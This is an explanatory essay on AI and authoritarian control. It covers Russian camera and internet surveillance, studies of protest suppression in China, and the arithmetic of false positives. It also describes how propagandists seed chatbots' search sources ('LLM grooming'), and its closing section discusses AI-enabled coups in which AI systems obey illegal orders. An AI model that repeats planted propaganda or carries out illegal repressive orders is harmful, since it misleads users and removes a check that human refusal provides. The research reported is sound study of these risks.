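The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned one such stop. According to the judgment, more than 3,000 cameras in Moscow had live facial recognition by September 2017, and the city extended it to the metro in spring 2018. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin protested alone on the metro, travelling with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whose prosecution had caused a public outcry.

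Police who were routinely monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. Human Rights Guide's *Glukhin v. Russia* relates his account of how they traced him:

- They used facial recognition on screenshots from the channel to find out who he was.
- They collected recordings from cameras in the stations he had passed through.
- Several days later they used live facial recognition to locate him, and arrested him.

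The officers who stopped him on a metro train supported part of this account by telling him that he was on a wanted list and that the metro's cameras had identified him. The European Court of Human Rights recorded this when it took up the case in 2021. A Russian court convicted him of an administrative offence for breaching the rules on public events. The police evidence included the Telegram screenshots.

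In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. His protest had been peaceful and had endangered nobody, and the Court found no "pressing social need" for the police to use facial recognition to identify and arrest him. It called the processing of his personal data "particularly intrusive" and held that live facial recognition requires even stronger safeguards than other uses of the technology.

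Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that the Court's judgment left room for police to use facial recognition under detailed rules with safeguards against arbitrary use. Even this limited ruling changed little inside Russia. Biometric Update's *ECJ hits Russia with human rights violations due to facial recognition use* explains that the country was subject to the Court's decisions only until 16 September 2022. The judges could still rule on events from 2019, but they had no practical way to make Moscow's police comply.

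Once the cameras are in place, police can easily add a new group of people to their watch list. In 2023 Moscow's military enlistment office said it would use the city's cameras to find men avoiding conscription. Someone who has never protested can therefore be stopped on the way to work, just as protesters have been.

Most of Russia is still far behind the capital. The Digital Development Ministry has begun a project, estimated to cost 2 billion roubles, to connect cameras across the country to a single platform. But in May 2026 only about 7% of Russia's 15 million cameras, or roughly a million, were connected to AI, according to The Insider.

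### Roskomnadzor's filters

Roskomnadzor, the state regulator of the internet and media, decides which websites Russians may open. It has installed filtering boxes on operators' networks under a 2019 law on the "sovereign internet". According to www1.ru's *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic* (2026), the boxes use deep packet inspection, which examines the data passing through as well as its destination address. Roskomnadzor controls the boxes directly and can block a site without asking the operator.

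AI can help at an earlier stage by finding material to block. Since 2023 the regulator has had a system called Oculus that searches images and video for banned content. For 2026 it budgeted 2.27 billion roubles, about $25 million, to add machine learning to its traffic filters, according to documents that Forbes Russia saw and CyberInsider (2026) summarised. One aim is to detect virtual private networks (VPNs). *The Kremlin Is Intensifying Digital Repression* (2026), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, adds that the new system is also meant to find copies of banned sites and analyse text, images, video and sound. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to stress the threat, but its account of the plan fits the Russian documents.

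Technical experts told The Insider they doubt that the Russian regulator Roskomnadzor's filters can analyse traffic with AI in real time, because the equipment lacks the computing power to run complex models on so much data. Roskomnadzor can still analyse stored traffic more slowly and list suspicious sites to block later.

Even the existing filters let some content through when traffic is heavy, and the system briefly broke down on the night of 22 March 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Kremlin to use taxes to take control of RuNet* (2026) reports that the government plans to raise capacity 2.5 times by 2030, at a cost of about 83.7 billion roubles. That is almost 37 times the AI budget for 2026, which suggests that Russia's censors still depend mainly on ordinary network equipment.

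The regulator also has orders to reach 92% effectiveness in blocking VPNs by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) regards this target as a standard bureaucratic device, because a vague goal lets an agency claim it spent its money properly whatever the result. Émigré Russian programmers write many of the VPNs used to get around the blocks, and they usually release an update soon after each new attempt to block them.

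### Max and its rivals

Encryption limits what the FSB can learn through SORM. If only the sender's and recipient's phones can decode a message, the FSB may record it but be unable to read it. The Russian government has responded by moving people to a messenger that it can influence.

This messenger, Max, belongs to the technology company VK. A test version appeared in March 2025, and since that September every phone and tablet sold in Russia has had to come with it installed, according to Kommersant's *Max в третьем квартале заработал 700 млн рублей* (2026). The state meanwhile blocked voice calls on Max's two main rivals, WhatsApp and Telegram, in August 2025, confirmed wider restrictions on both that October, and slowed Telegram further in February 2026. Mobile operators then agreed to stop charging for the data Max uses, as The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for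 State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026) reported in July.

VK puts Max's daily audience at 90 million, up from about 22 million a year earlier. Vechernyaya Kazan's *В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров* (2026) reports that a deputy digital minister in the Russian region of Tatarstan conceded that Max's popularity was "the result of restrictions". But he added that so many people would not use a truly inconvenient service.

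Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian digital rights group, says Max's privacy policy allows it to pass data to the FSB, the interior ministry and the tax service on request. Researchers who studied the app's code found that it could track location, list a phone's other programs, log typing and record sound and video. Both claims come from UA.News' *У рф заявили про залучення 140 мільйонів користувачів до шпигунського месенджера Max*, a Ukrainian report based on The Moscow Times. The ability to record sound does not prove eavesdropping, since any app with voice messages needs it. The European Union nevertheless imposed sanctions on Max and VK in July 2026, describing the app as full of surveillance tools, according to CNews' *Мессенджер «Макс» попал под санкции «за шпионаж». VK тоже зацепило* (2026).

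The campaign has not driven people off the foreign services. Kommersant's *Новый app развития* (2026) cites Digital Budget's estimates for Android phones. Between September 2025 and September 2026, WhatsApp's monthly audience fell by 30%, from 82 million to 57.9 million, but it grew again in July and August as people found ways around the blocks. Telegram's audience rose by 26%, to 114 million. Many Russians evidently installed Max and kept their old apps.

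Foreign companies have also hindered Russia by removing Max from their app stores, Apple in June 2026 and Google in July. The app was still missing from both in December, when an outage cut off users in several regions, according to Mosregtoday's *Не грузятся сообщения и каналы*.

### Propaganda in Western chatbots

The Russian state can influence Russian chatbots more easily than Western ones. The Insider reports that YandexGPT and GigaChat, the best-known Russian models, are heavily censored. Yandex's assistant Alice supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. To influence Western chatbots, propagandists have to get material into the text used to train the models or the web pages they search before answering. Researchers call this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large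 language model).

The "Pravda" network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes a test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, prompted 10 chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. It used three styles of prompt for each story, which produced 450 responses. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of them. They debunked it in 48% and gave no answer in 18%, according to ITC.ua.

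Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect than NewsGuard had. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had used obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and had counted as failures some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 prompts to each of four chatbots, running every prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support a falsehood.

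NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34 citations. The other 20 came from prompts the researchers wrote to match very specific Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was "data voids", subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that a chatbot searching the web finds mostly poor sources.

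Later studies looked beyond the Pravda network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, counted citations of any source tied to the Russian state. Demos, a British think tank, tested chatbots on 50 stories from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported the results in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) puts the number of answers at 3,000. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects that mainstream media had barely covered.

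| Test | Chatbots or models | Answers | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | 450 | Repeated a false Pravda story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 416 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 4 | 300 | Cited a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | 5 | about 3,000 | Endorsed a claim or treated it as legitimate | 16.6% |
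| Global Disinformation Index | 2 | 256 | Repeated a contested or false claim | about 70% |

The shares differ so much largely because the researchers asked different questions. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network. The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots named the network as a source in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz.

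The 70% figure also needs careful reading, because an answer can repeat a claim without endorsing it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 48% of Mistral Large's presented it as true. The researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral reported finding no evidence for the claim in some answers and stated it as fact in others.

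Volnoye also shows why a data void does not rule out manipulation. Reliable outlets had not covered the village's capture because it had not happened. Anyone can create such a void by inventing an event, and their own account will then be the easiest to find.

Nobody has good data on how often ordinary users see such answers. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. It applied the 18% rate to all chatbot answers about Ukraine, although a third of the questions behind that rate explicitly asked for pro-Russian material. Using the 11% rate for neutral questions would lower the estimate to about 310,000. But the calculation also assumes that people who use chatbots for news do so only once a month, which probably makes the estimate too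 low.

### What holds Russia back

Sanctions prevent Russia from buying advanced AI chips openly. The Insider reports that Russia gets them through semi-legal schemes at higher prices, and relies on China for servers, processors and ready-made algorithms. Chinese suppliers can therefore influence how fast Russia's surveillance grows.

Russia also lacks people who can make the technology work. The FSB hired Mikord, an IT company in Kazan with ties to former senior officials, to build a system called "Spider". It was supposed to read the news, pick out activists and opposition figures, and predict protests. Mikord could not get language models to work reliably across the FSB's closed network and the open internet, and the project stopped. Duty officers went back to writing daily summaries with their older tools. The emigration of programmers makes such failures more likely, and some of those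 who left now write the VPNs that Roskomnadzor is trying to block.

These weaknesses matter less because the Russian state does not need to watch everyone closely. In Xinjiang, Chinese police sent thousands of people to camps in a single week. Russia's security services also collect data on almost everyone, but they act against far fewer people and rely on broad laws and well-publicised punishments to frighten the rest. Riot police did not need AI to beat protesters in Moscow in the summer of Glukhin's protest, nor did a court need it to imprison Kotov for repeatedly joining unauthorised demonstrations.

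The Kyiv Independent's *Few thought Russia could build a surveillance state* attributes Russia's progress to force, gradually increasing pressure that met little public opposition, and private companies that the state made do much of the work. Russia may differ from China partly because it lacks the means. Its planned national camera platform and 2030 filtering targets suggest that officials would like to watch many more people than they can today.

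## Does AI surveillance protect regimes from revolt?

Rulers buy AI surveillance partly to prevent revolt, but it is hard to tell whether it works. Police tend to buy the most where they have had the most unrest, so a simple comparison of cities would link AI surveillance with more protest, even if the surveillance had prevented some of it.

### Police contracts and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to get around this problem in *AI-tocracy* by using the weather. They used news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest (protests, public demands and threats) in China between 2014 and 2020. They also matched a finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts to 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software, and found about 28,000 contracts with police and other public security agencies. In one of these contracts, from August 2018,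 a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

The economists compared prefectures, the level of local government below the province. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely numbers vary), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. One standard deviation of unrest was about 18 episodes in a quarter, compared with an average of 2.4. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs.

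A booming city might have both more protests and more money for its police, so the economists looked for unrest that had little to do with local prosperity. They used weather, since a storm can keep people at home or cause hardship that brings them out to protest. They gave a statistical procedure 18 weather measures and let it pick the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. When they looked only at the unrest these combinations predicted, they found that police still bought more facial recognition afterward, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

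The economists also used the weather to test whether the purchases reduce later protest. Weather that favours unrest caused less of it in prefectures where the police already owned more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in that AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. An increase of one standard deviation in a combined measure of AI and cameras cut it by about half. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest.

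This is the best evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest, but police AI, unlike the weather, was not distributed by chance. Prefectures with a lot of it may differ from others in ways that also discourage protest. Beraja and colleagues checked some of these differences. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not have the same effect, which suggests that good local administration is not the explanation. A recent history of unrest did not explain the result either. These checks cannot rule out other factors that accompany police AI in particular. For example, an aggressive police chief might buy the software and also jail more organisers. The statistical evidence is also modest, because two of the four main versions of the test miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

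The study also counts only unrest that reached the news. If police with more AI also keep more protests out of the news, the study exaggerates AI's effect. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. Even so, a fall in local protest does not show that AI protects a regime against revolution, and the economists do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

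The companies that won the contracts also gained. In the two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. The increase probably occurred because police work gives companies access to government data, such as street camera video, which they can also use to train commercial products. The contracts also roughly tripled a company's likelihood of starting to export. Beraja and colleagues could not rule out that police had picked companies that were about to grow anyway, although the companies' output had not been rising unusually fast beforehand. If the effect is real, repression helps fund better AI, which makes repression easier.

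### Arrests and the survival of regimes

A ruler who cannot identify his enemies may have to keep everyone reasonably content. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance removes this need by revealing who his committed opponents are. The theory predicts that he will then use more targeted repression, such as arresting these opponents, and spend less on benefits for everyone else.

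Xu tested this in China with a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in places that gained surveillance with changes elsewhere over the same period. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) reports that surveillance led to more arrests of political activists and fewer public goods. It concludes that citizens of a dictatorship are worse off when their government is better informed.

This kind of design assumes that the two groups of places would have changed in the same way without the new surveillance. That assumption would be wrong if officials had installed the surveillance first where they were already planning a crackdown. Arrests also do not prove that a regime is safer. Arresting an organiser might prevent a protest, or it might anger people who had stayed out of politics.

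*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) describes how the digital age at first raised hopes of democratic change. The internet and social media made it easier for ordinary people to organise, and mass protest became the main threat to the typical authoritarian regime. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, by the same three political scientists, argues that rulers have since used the technology to their own advantage. It describes digital autocracies as "far more durable" than both earlier regimes and current ones that use less technology.

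This kind of comparison cannot show that the technology is why regimes survive. A regime that can run a large digital surveillance system probably also has money and a competent bureaucracy, which would help it survive anyway. Comparing today's regimes with earlier ones has a similar problem, because much else has changed. The argument also concerns digital tools in general, so it provides little evidence of what AI adds.

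### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

China is the largest exporter of surveillance AI, with the United States close behind. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) used company announcements and news reports to find 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China accounted for 250 of them and the United States for 215. China had customers in 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, and the United States had customers in 57.

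The average established democracy in the data made 18 purchases of surveillance AI from all sellers combined, while the average autocracy or weak democracy made between 8 and 9. China's deals were almost evenly split between the two groups. The link with authoritarian rule appears only when the economists control for the buyers' wealth and compare surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots. On that measure, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy, while American sales had no such bias.

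Neither Chinese foreign aid nor American companies' refusals to sell explained this pattern. Microsoft adopted the first policy of refusing such sales in 2018, and the Chinese pattern was already visible, though weaker, in earlier deals. Chinese companies may simply make products that suit these customers, since they developed many of those products for police worried about unrest.

The timing of purchases supports this explanation. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with an increase of about 7 to 10 percentage points in the chance of a purchase that year, with no similar increase in the years just before or after. Established democracies did not show this pattern. Purchases of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest, but purchases of American AI did not.

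Beraja and colleagues also examined whether the buyers became more repressive. Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese AI during unrest saw a larger decline in election quality between the mid-2000s and about 2020. The measure covered harassment of the opposition, media bias, violence and the presence of election monitors. The economists suggest that governments tightening their control both buy AI and weaken elections, and do not claim that the AI caused the decline. Purchases of AI from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though the estimate was less certain. This suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than where the technology comes from.

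Most of the buyers that cause concern were undemocratic before they bought the technology, and many were already becoming more repressive. The technology may have helped them, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that had bought an above-average amount of Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that had bought less. With so few countries, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five if the AI had made no difference.

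Russian companies also make strong facial recognition software. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and colleagues, cites an American government agency's ranking in which Chinese companies held the top four places and a Russian company was also in the top ten. But only China and the United States had sold enough for the economists to test whether sales follow unrest, so the data cannot show whether rulers who face protests also turn to Russia.

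More recent deals continue the trade with China. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which campaigns against dictatorship, describes a "Smart Police" system in Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh. Its 487 cameras can track people and vehicles, and will send video to a single command centre. China-backed partners are providing money and technical help. Cambodian officials say the cameras will protect residents and tourists, but police could also use them against critics. Saudi Arabia has signed agreements on city management with Huawei, ByteDance and Lenovo, although the details remain unclear.

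A regime may also not need imports. According to HRF's summary, a South Korean research centre concluded from North Korean university publications that the country probably has working facial recognition. Sanctions bar North Korea from buying advanced AI chips, and most of its hardware dates from 2016 to 2018 or consists of smuggled second-hand chips.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI cannot give rulers the control they hope for. They accept that AI helps police find a person whose photograph is already on file, but doubt that it can pick out, from millions of ordinary people, the few who might become a threat.

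Software of this kind usually gives each person a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which a person counts as dangerous. If the threshold is too low, the system flags too many innocent people (false positives), which creates resentment and wastes police time. If it is too high, the system misses too many real threats (false negatives), and opponents can organise unseen. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

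The choice is especially difficult because real threats are rare. The share of a population that really has the property a system is looking for is called the base rate. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. Suppose that it judges both groups correctly 99% of the time:

- It flags 99% of the 10 real threats, which is about 10 people.
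- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, which is about 10,000 people.

Only about one in 1,000 people on the resulting list is a real threat, because even a low error rate produces many false alarms when the system screens an enormous number of people. Police who investigate the whole list will spend nearly all their time on innocent people. If they ignore it, the government has paid for a system it doesn't use.

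Better data and software could make wrongful flags rarer, though some errors will always remain. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far in claiming that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the list would contain about 100 innocent people. Whether accuracy can improve this much when people are trying to mislead the system is a harder question.

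### Evasion and false information

A model that predicts behaviour is trained on past data, and people can change their behaviour once they know what it detects. Censored users invent new slang, move from public posts to private chats or leave their phones at home. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and activists in Moscow tried make-up designed to confuse facial recognition. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people know it is a target. The police can retrain the model, but by then people may have changed their behaviour again.

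Evading surveillance is harder when the police combine several kinds of data. They may trace a masked protester through his phone, as happened in China in 2022. Leaving the phone at home avoids this but makes organising harder. Surveillance can therefore weaken a movement even when its members hide from it.

Officials can also mislead the system. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials know what their superiors want to hear. They may leave out incidents if the leadership demands stability, or exaggerate threats to look hardworking if it demands vigilance. A model trained on their reports will repeat these errors, and its output may look more objective than the reports themselves.

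This is a new form of the dictator's dilemma, an old problem in which a ruler gets less truthful information the more people fear him. Fear makes people obey, but it also stops them from admitting that a policy has failed or that the public is angry. In a democracy, leaders hear such news through newspapers, elections and protests, whether they want to or not. A dictator who has silenced these sources has to rely on subordinates whose careers may suffer if they tell him the truth.

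Ordinary people also hide what they think, as the surveys of support for China's Communist Party suggested. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and it can make a revolt very hard to predict. Someone who hates the government but believes that nearly everyone else supports it has good reason to stay at home. If a few people protest and go unpunished, he may discover that his neighbours feel as he does and join the protest, which may then persuade others to join. A country can therefore seem calm until shortly before a revolt.

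Surveillance can increase preference falsification, since people who believe the state reads their messages will write loyal ones. Xu argues that surveillance also lets dictators learn what individual citizens really think. Both can be true, because people can easily praise the government in a message but find it much harder to disguise every call, journey and payment. A regime might therefore become good at identifying organisers while still misjudging how angry the wider public is.

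### China's health codes and Iran's cameras

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's pandemic controls. The health codes on people's phones could keep them off trains and confine them to their homes. Some people had to quarantine because a phone company got their location wrong, and they often had no workable way to appeal.

In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes red for bank depositors who planned to travel there to protest. The depositors could not withdraw their money from several rural banks after a corruption scandal. People still protested over the frozen accounts that July, and the protest ended in violence.

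The officials in Henan knew exactly which people they wanted to stop. They did not need to predict anything, so the case is a poor example of the base-rate problem. The case shows how easily officials can misuse a system built for public health. Such misuse can also hurt the government, because people who see a health code used against bank customers have less reason to trust it in an epidemic.

Wider protests came later that year. In October, banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacked surveillance and called for resistance to the "dictator". In November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in what became known as the White Paper protests. The sheets contained no forbidden words for software to find, but everyone understood what they meant. On 7 December, the government announced its biggest relaxation of pandemic rules until then. It also detained or pressured some protesters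 and suppressed discussion of the protests.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call this sequence "threshold whiplash", in which the state tightens control until resentment becomes dangerous, then suddenly relaxes it. In their view, surveillance designed to pick out individuals could not cope with a grievance shared by so many people. The lockdowns had affected loyal citizens as well as critics, so people could easily guess that others were angry too.

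The protests show that extensive surveillance cannot always prevent large demonstrations. They don't establish that false positives caused the unrest, because strict lockdowns would have angered people even if every code had been correct. Economic strain had also given the government a reason to change course. Surveillance did help police find protesters afterwards, and the Communist Party stayed in power, conceding on pandemic rules but giving up no political control.

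After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the law by not covering their hair. Many women continued to defy the law. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the revolution of 1979. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias. They write that more than 30,000 people may have died, but they give no source for that figure.

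The uprising shows that people may protest in huge numbers even when they know that cameras can identify them. It was not a direct test of software that predicts revolt, because Iran had built these cameras to enforce a dress code. Once huge numbers of people were protesting, the regime's survival depended on men who were willing to shoot, so it matters whether more capable AI could replace soldiers and police.

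### When false alarms matter less

The 10,000 false flags in the earlier example come from a single check, but police can usually run a second on everyone the first flagged. If the second check were also 99% accurate, and its errors were independent of the first's, it would clear all but about 100 of the innocent people. The table extends the example to a third check.

| Independent checks | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flagged people who are real threats |
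|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | about 100 | about 1 in 11 |
| Three | 9.7 | about 1 | about 9 in 10 |

The extra checks miss very few real threats, so on these assumptions the base-rate problem almost disappears. In practice, different checks are unlikely to make independent errors. A man who has borrowed his brother's phone might look suspicious to two programs if both rely on phone records. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the first one's mistakes, 5,000 innocent people would remain on the list. A check by a person may not be independent either, because an officer who sees that the computer has flagged someone may simply agree. Sania and colleagues found that human oversight could become meaningless if users failed to follow the rules for it.

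Much also depends on how long each check takes. If an officer needed a day to look into each flagged person, 40 officers could work through 10,000 cases in a year of 250 working days. A police force responsible for a million people could probably manage that, but not if the system rescanned everyone each morning and produced thousands of new alerts. Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly warn that human review can create a backlog that cancels out the software's speed. An AI able to investigate the alerts itself would shorten the backlog.

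The result also depends on whom the regime is looking for. Perhaps ten people in a million are would-be bombers, but many more may dislike the government. Suppose that 5% of the million would join a protest if they thought it was safe. The same 99% accurate system would flag about 49,500 of them and 9,500 other people, so more than four in five of those flagged would be potential protesters. The regime would then have found too many opponents to arrest, but it could still watch them more closely or stop them from travelling at a tense moment.

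A regime willing to detain innocent people can tolerate a very inaccurate list of suspects. In Xinjiang the authorities detained most of the people their platform flagged in one week. Detainees and their families suffered for the mistakes, and they had no independent court or free press to hold officials accountable. False positives limit a ruler only if they hurt him, for example by wasting police time, losing him support or risking a revolt. A government can reduce this harm to itself by directing its harshest measures at a minority with few allies. China's lockdowns, by contrast, affected people across the country, which made the anger much harder to contain.

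Surveillance may also work through fear, even without producing an accurate list. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare it to the panopticon, a prison the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that one guard could look into any cell at any time. Prisoners cannot tell when the guard is watching, so they have to behave as if he always is. Similarly, people may censor themselves because they believe an algorithm monitors everything, even if it does not.

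The base-rate problem does little to weaken this kind of deterrence. In the example of a million people, a loyal citizen has a 1% chance of being flagged and a dissident has a 99% chance. Someone thinking of organising a protest therefore has good reason to fear being flagged, even though nearly everyone on the list is innocent. But being flagged is frightening only if it has consequences. If police could punish just 100 of the 10,000 flagged people, chosen at random, the dissident's risk of punishment would fall to about 1%.

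Fear also has weaknesses as a method of control. Anastasopoulos and Lian think that the threat loses force once people see the system fail, because they realise the state was bluffing. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes people follow rules in daily life, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying. The Chinese police contracts also suggest that the appearance of surveillance is not enough, since cameras alone did not reduce unrest but facial recognition did. A government that relies on fear may therefore have to keep punishing people to show that the threat is real.

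## What could more capable AI let a ruler do without people's help?

A ruler needs people to read intercepted letters, guard prisons and pay taxes, and if enough of them stop, his rule ends. Much of the fear about advanced AI starts from this dependence. If machines replaced soldiers, officials and taxpayers, far fewer people could weaken a ruler by refusing to cooperate.

East Germany shows how many people a state once needed just to watch its population. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to the BStU, the German agency that looked after the Stasi's files. That was roughly one person in 60 in a country of fewer than 17 million. Stasi officers opened post, eavesdropped on critics and secretly broke into their flats. Yet in December 1989 protesters began to occupy the Stasi's offices, and in January they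 stormed its Berlin headquarters. The leadership could no longer count on armed men to use force, and without them the Stasi's files were little use.

Soldiers' refusal was even more decisive in Moscow in August 1991. Hardliners in the Soviet government, including the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, held out in the parliament building while a crowd surrounded it. Officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm it. The coup soon collapsed, and the Soviet Union broke up before the end of the year.

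A single refusal is often not enough to stop a ruler's order. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Communist Party replaced him, and his army went in.

Political scientists use the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a ruler must keep. This group can be very small compared with the population, but it has always had to include people with weapons. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this need by replacing armed people with systems loyal to one person.

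### Listeners, censors and officials

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much labour AI could supply. By 2030, the largest AI company may own chips that can perform about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies of a human-level worker. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800, so even 1 million copies would do the work of almost 5 million employees, more than 50 times the Stasi's full-time staff.

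The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, so the estimate is rough. The estimate is also for the world's largest AI company, and few dictators are likely to control anything comparable. But fewer than 5 million extra officers would be enough to change how a secret police force worked.

AI is already taking over much of the work of going through intercepted messages. A Stasi officer had to listen to a tape to learn whether it mattered, whereas Russian officers can now search automatic transcripts. But officers still choose most of the targets and decide what to do about them. AI might also be able to act as a case officer for every citizen, following each person's messages for years and befriending them online under a false name to find out what they think, but this is still conjecture.

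Censorship in China still needs people because software struggles with satire and with the party's changing rules. To replace human censors, AI would have to infer from a speech or a sudden dismissal what had just become unacceptable. If AI replaced them, people would lose the occasional protection of a censor who allows a joke because he finds it funny.

Administration may matter more than either. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. For example, a tax office that can audit only one business in a hundred could use AI to audit all of them, then prosecute only those whose owners supported the opposition. Chinese courts and prosecutors already use AI to recommend sentences and draft judgments, but a person still confirms the result, and no government has yet handed a whole ministry to AI.

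Officials can also refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre in the United States. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official obeyed, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon left office within ten months. An AI system given such an order might have carried it out without anyone outside the White House noticing at first.

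AI would not have to be so obedient. Davidson and colleagues expect governments to face pressure to make their AI systems follow the law as well as leaders' instructions, and a well-built system might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened official. But that pressure would come from courts, legislatures and the press, so it would be weakest in states that are already authoritarian.

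### Police and soldiers

To repress people without human help, a ruler would most need to replace those who use force. Cameras can already find protesters, but officers still have to arrest them. When Davidson and colleagues wrote their report in 2025, armed forces designed their AI systems to follow instructions and left human operators responsible for obeying the law. Fully autonomous forces that could replace an army did not exist.

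Cost might not rule out such forces for long. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its working life, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But they add that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks. Armed drones could probably clear a crowd from a square long before any robot could search a flat, guard a prison or bring in a suspect alive.

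A ruler might need to automate only the tasks that people might refuse, such as firing on a crowd, and could leave ordinary police work to humans. In Moscow the plotters needed one reliable unit for one night. In Iran in January 2026 the regime found men willing to shoot, but a ruler with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about whether he could find them.

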